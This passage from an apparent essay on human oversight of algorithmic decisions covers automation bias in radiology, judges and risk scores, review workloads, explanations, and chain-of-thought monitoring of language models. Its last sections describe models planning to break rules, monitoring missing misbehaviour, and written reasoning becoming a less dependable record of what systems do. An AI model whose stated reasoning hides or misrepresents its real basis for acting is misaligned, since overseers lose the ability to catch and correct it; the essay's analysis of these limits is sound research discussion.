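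Studies show that radiologists can give AI advice too much weight or too little. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists often gave the AI too little weight. They concluded that, unless radiologists could correct such errors, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

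The later MASAI results are more encouraging, but the software in that trial did more than make suggestions for radiologists to approve. The trial also didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

The evidence on judges is harder to interpret. Most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm they overrode, but Stevenson and Doleac's later work suggests that judges sometimes depart from risk scores because they have aims besides preventing crime. A judge who gives a young defendant a shorter sentence out of mercy may prevent less crime, but she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In Allegheny County, too, staff who distrusted the scores may have made decisions fairer.

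Sign-off is most useful when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, such as what a caller has just told a social worker, or has to weigh something the score leaves out. The reviewer also needs enough time. An official who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, one official can review only 48 a day, and the agency would need nine officials to review all 400. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that sign-off becomes a rubber stamp unless people have the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output.

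An agency that has one official review all 400 cases pays her salary, waits for her approval and loses some of the AI's correct decisions when she overrides them at random, yet she catches few of its errors. She may also take the blame for decisions she had no real chance to check. The agency would probably do better to have her review 48 cases properly, some picked at random and others because the system was uncertain.

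When a minister signs an AI-written climate plan, her signature adds little evidence that the plan will work, but it shows who authorised it, and voters can remove her. This accountability is valuable even if she never improves the plan's carbon prices.

### Reasons from the system itself

Post hoc explanations are the most obvious substitute for a readable model, and in some ways the least reliable. They can help investigators find faults. Babic and colleagues imagine a readable rule for allocating organs that is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. They use the example to show that understanding a system doesn't always increase trust, but it also shows why people want explanations, since nobody would fix the rule without finding the fault. However, a post hoc method might miss the sports car penalty. Pamuk adds that the experts who build such an explanation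 choose which parts of the model to emphasise, so they can also hide parts of it.

An accurate explanation can create problems too. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU suggested showing people what would have changed a decision. This gives them a way to get a better result, but Pamuk argues that it also gives the state more power over them. If a child-protection agency told parents that moving house or getting mental health treatment would lower their risk score, most would feel they had to do it, even if the advice made no sense to them. Whoever chose which change to mention would therefore influence how those parents live.

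Many current language models appear to offer a better explanation, because they write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. People or other AI systems can read this reasoning and may notice that a model plans to break a rule. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from many organisations, called this a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last.

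That warning now looks justified. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so the systems' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what they are doing. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

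A system's written reasoning can still give investigators a lead, and officials can test any argument it contains. But an agency shouldn't treat it as a record of why the system made its decision. A refused applicant who receives a fluent page of reasons may be less likely to appeal than one who receives none, even if those reasons had nothing to do with the decision.

Developers might be able to keep the reasoning more reliable by building models differently. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. If that meant using a less capable model, it would also have an opportunity cost. The loss would be small when people can test the results, because they could use the more capable model and check its output. It could be much larger for climate policy, where people have fewer other ways to catch a mistake.
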